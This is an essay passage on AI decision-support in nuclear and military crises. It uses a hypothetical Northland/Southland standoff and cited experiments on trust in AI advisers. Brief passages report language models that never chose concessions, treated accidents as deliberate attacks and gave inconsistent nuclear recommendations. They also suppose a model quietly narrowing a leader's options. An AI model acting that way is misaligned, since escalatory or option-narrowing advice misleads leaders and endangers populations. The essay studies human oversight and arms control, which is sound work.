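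People sometimes ignore AI advice altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if he was clearly hostile. Labels that imitated AI object recognition made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. The cadets apparently relied on what they could see for themselves. Northland's president can't observe Southland's intentions directly, so she has less evidence to check a mistaken assessment against.

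Accounts of the war in Gaza seem to contradict these experiments. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that operators approved targets from a system called Lavender after as little as 20 seconds. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, notes that their testimony remains largely unverified, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong. But even if individual soldiers are sceptical, their commanders can set rules that require them to trust a system more than it deserves, a possibility that none of these experiments tested.

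### A faulty adviser in a nuclear crisis

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, describes the experiment closest to the president's situation. The experiment put 113 people, most without relevant expertise, through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data.

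In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed model estimated a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Participants' experience of the adviser | Launched a strike |
|---|---|
| It had seemed reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| It had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |
| They had no adviser | 8.8% |

The percentages may represent only eleven, four and three people, so the exact rates are uncertain. No group received the same advice from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. But the result suggests that a model with a good record can be dangerous when it fails, and that people become more careful after seeing it fail once.

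Exercises could give officials that experience before a crisis. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés played through a five-turn Arctic crisis against an AI opponent, and the organisers assessed whether its moves resembled Russian practice. The US Army's Command and General Staff College has used language models to help analyse courses of action, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that the rest of the army do the same.

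Military Strategy Magazine reports that in trials at the US Army War College, language models couldn't calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember enough of a long task. An officer with a map and a calculator can catch many of those mistakes, but has no comparable way to check a model's claim that Southland is bluffing.

Experts may slow down to question an unfamiliar AI adviser. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes offering a hypothetical AI assistant to experts working through a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan. The experts wanted to know how it reached its recommendations, and they weighed its advice against that of the people in the room. But one compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a group short of time might go along with a system it considered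 brilliant.

### How an adviser influences a choice

Checking a model's recommendation isn't enough if the model has already shaped the choice. Rautenbach argues that decision support affects how people frame a problem and which options they notice. Suppose the president would have accepted a deal in which both armies withdraw from the port, but the model lists only a blockade, an air strike and reinforcements. She can reject the model's preferred option, the air strike, and order the blockade without anyone having mentioned the deal. The omission is plausible because no model in Payne's tournament ever chose a concession.

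A model could also widen a leader's choices by suggesting options her advisers had overlooked. Whether it mostly widens or narrows them may depend partly on who built it. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded departments to develop the most capable systems, so a defence ministry's assumptions could gain more influence than those of the diplomats.

An agent's estimates of likelihood can influence a decision as much as its recommendations. In Tao's experiment, participants tended to launch once they believed the chance of an enemy launch was above about 61 percent. For someone with that threshold, an assessment from the model that raised her estimate from 55 to 67 percent would change the decision, even though she still made it herself. A precise figure may also hide how little evidence supports it.

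The way advice is displayed can also affect how much time a leader thinks is left. Suppose Southland's troops could reach Midland's capital in six to fourteen hours, and negotiators need eight. If the screen shows only "six hours", the president will rule out talks that might have succeeded, whereas if she sees the whole range, she may let the negotiators try while her forces prepare.

### One answer or a hundred

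The president may also not know that the model's advice varies between runs. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the same model sometimes gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice in response to the same prompt. Suppose that 100 runs of Northland's crisis file would produce "wait" 55 times, "mobilise" 30 times and "strike" 15 times. A busy officer runs it once and gets "strike". He writes in the president's briefing that the system predicts an advance on the capital and recommends striking Southland's supply lines. She cannot tell from the briefing that 85 of the 100 runs would have recommended waiting or mobilising.

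Suppose she responds like the participants in Tao's experiment, with a 31 percent chance of ordering a strike if a trusted model recommends one and a 9 percent chance otherwise. Suppose also that her chance would be 9 percent if she saw all 100 results.

| What the president sees | How often | Chance that she orders a strike |
|---|---|---|
| One run recommending a strike | 15% | 31% |
| One run recommending something else | 85% | 9% |
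| All 100 results | Always | 9% |

With a single run, the overall chance of a strike is 0.15 × 31% + 0.85 × 9%, or about 12 percent. That is only about three points above 9 percent, but in 15 percent of cases a random draw more than triples the chance, to 31 percent.

Reporting a single answer also makes the system easy to abuse. An officer who favoured a strike could rerun the file until the model recommended one, which would take about seven runs on average. Attaching a record of every run to the briefing would expose this. A majority vote would normally give the president "wait", but it would hide the 15 runs that gave a different answer.

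Showing the president the spread of recommendations across repeated runs can also mislead. If 15 percent of runs recommend a strike, that doesn't mean a strike has a 15 percent chance of being right. Repeating runs of one model doesn't remove a bias they all share, which an article in War on the Rocks compares to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The president also needs to see results from different models and from differently worded files, and to know which reports the advice depends on.

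### Showing a rival that people are in control

Northland's president may filter the model's advice well, but Southland also has to believe that she does. Northland could invite Southland's officers to an exercise in which a general approves every order, but they would learn only what happened that day. Northland could install new software overnight, or tell the general to approve whatever appears on his screen. Arms control has often relied on things that are harder to hide or change, such as missile silos, which take a long time to build and can be photographed by satellite. Satellites can't show how carefully an officer reads a recommendation.

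Even if Northland accepted the security risk of publishing its software, Southland couldn't be sure that Northland was using the published version. Southland might measure how quickly Northland's forces respond in exercises, since a response within seconds would suggest automation. But a slow response would be weak evidence of human review, because engineers can program a delay.

Physical arrangements may be better evidence. The Arms Control Association recommends separating early-warning systems from those that authorise nuclear launches, so that a person has to transfer information between them. This is meant to prevent accidents, but rebuilding a connection should also take longer than changing a software setting, so an inspection would remain informative for longer. But inspectors would need access to some of Northland's most secret equipment.

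Evidence that people control Northland's weapons can strengthen deterrence even if it is incomplete. Suppose Southland puts the chance of an unprovoked strike at 2 percent if people control the weapons and 20 percent if a machine does. If Southland is 70 percent confident that people are in control, it puts the overall chance at 7.4 percent. Evidence that raised its confidence to 90 percent would lower that to 3.8 percent. With the payoffs used earlier, the chance of retaliation needed to deter Southland would fall from about 16 to about 13 percent. Northland would benefit as long as the same evidence didn't lower Southland's estimate of the chance of retaliation by more than about three percentage points.

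### What governments could agree on

Agreeing on shared definitions would be the easiest step. According to the Arms Control Association, in July 2026 the nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice. "Human in the loop" can describe both a president who studies independent evidence and an officer who clicks "approve" after 20 seconds. A definition could require that the person has information from outside the model, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse. It would also answer Russia's complaint that such terms are undefined. The main objections are that governments may have accepted the principle of human control because it is vague, and that a state could sign a precise definition and secretly ignore it. Definitions are still worth having because without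 them nobody can say what counts as a violation.

Failure notices would address the danger that one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon and of signs of interference with their warning systems. Models in Payne's tournament treated accidents as deliberate attacks. A believable notice could therefore prevent a great deal of harm, but a state could also attack on purpose and blame its software.

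Even an honest notice might backfire. Chivvis and Kavanagh report that participants in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment were more willing to retaliate when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. Northland would therefore do better to combine a notice with visible action, such as grounding the drones involved. It would also have to decide what counts as a failure, because a model that recommends a strike in one run out of fifty may be working as its developers expected.

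Hotlines let leaders explain an ambiguous military movement without revealing any software. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages could travel. A call from Northland's president would show Southland that a person was paying attention, though she might be repeating her model's mistake. Hotlines also depend on the other side answering, and China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A secure line that both sides have tested is more important now that recordings can be faked convincingly, since a leader may doubt a voice or video that arrives any other way.

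Exchanges on testing would go further, because each side would learn how the other checks its systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the United States assess, among other risks, how often a model produces false information and how people work with it. Rivals could compare such methods without revealing their results. The CSIS experiment offers some support for these exchanges, because players who didn't know how a rival used AI recommended harder strikes once fighting had begun.

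However, a test may reveal little about a real crisis. Shanahan writes that no single current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole American nuclear command system, and considers exercises crucial but insufficient. Northland might also demonstrate a careful model and then use a different one. Both sides could avoid some of these problems by running the same openly available model on the same invented crises, including some where one side withdraws. They would learn which tests expose dangerous advice without disclosing their own systems, but Southland would still have to take Northland's word that it had applied those tests to the model its president uses.
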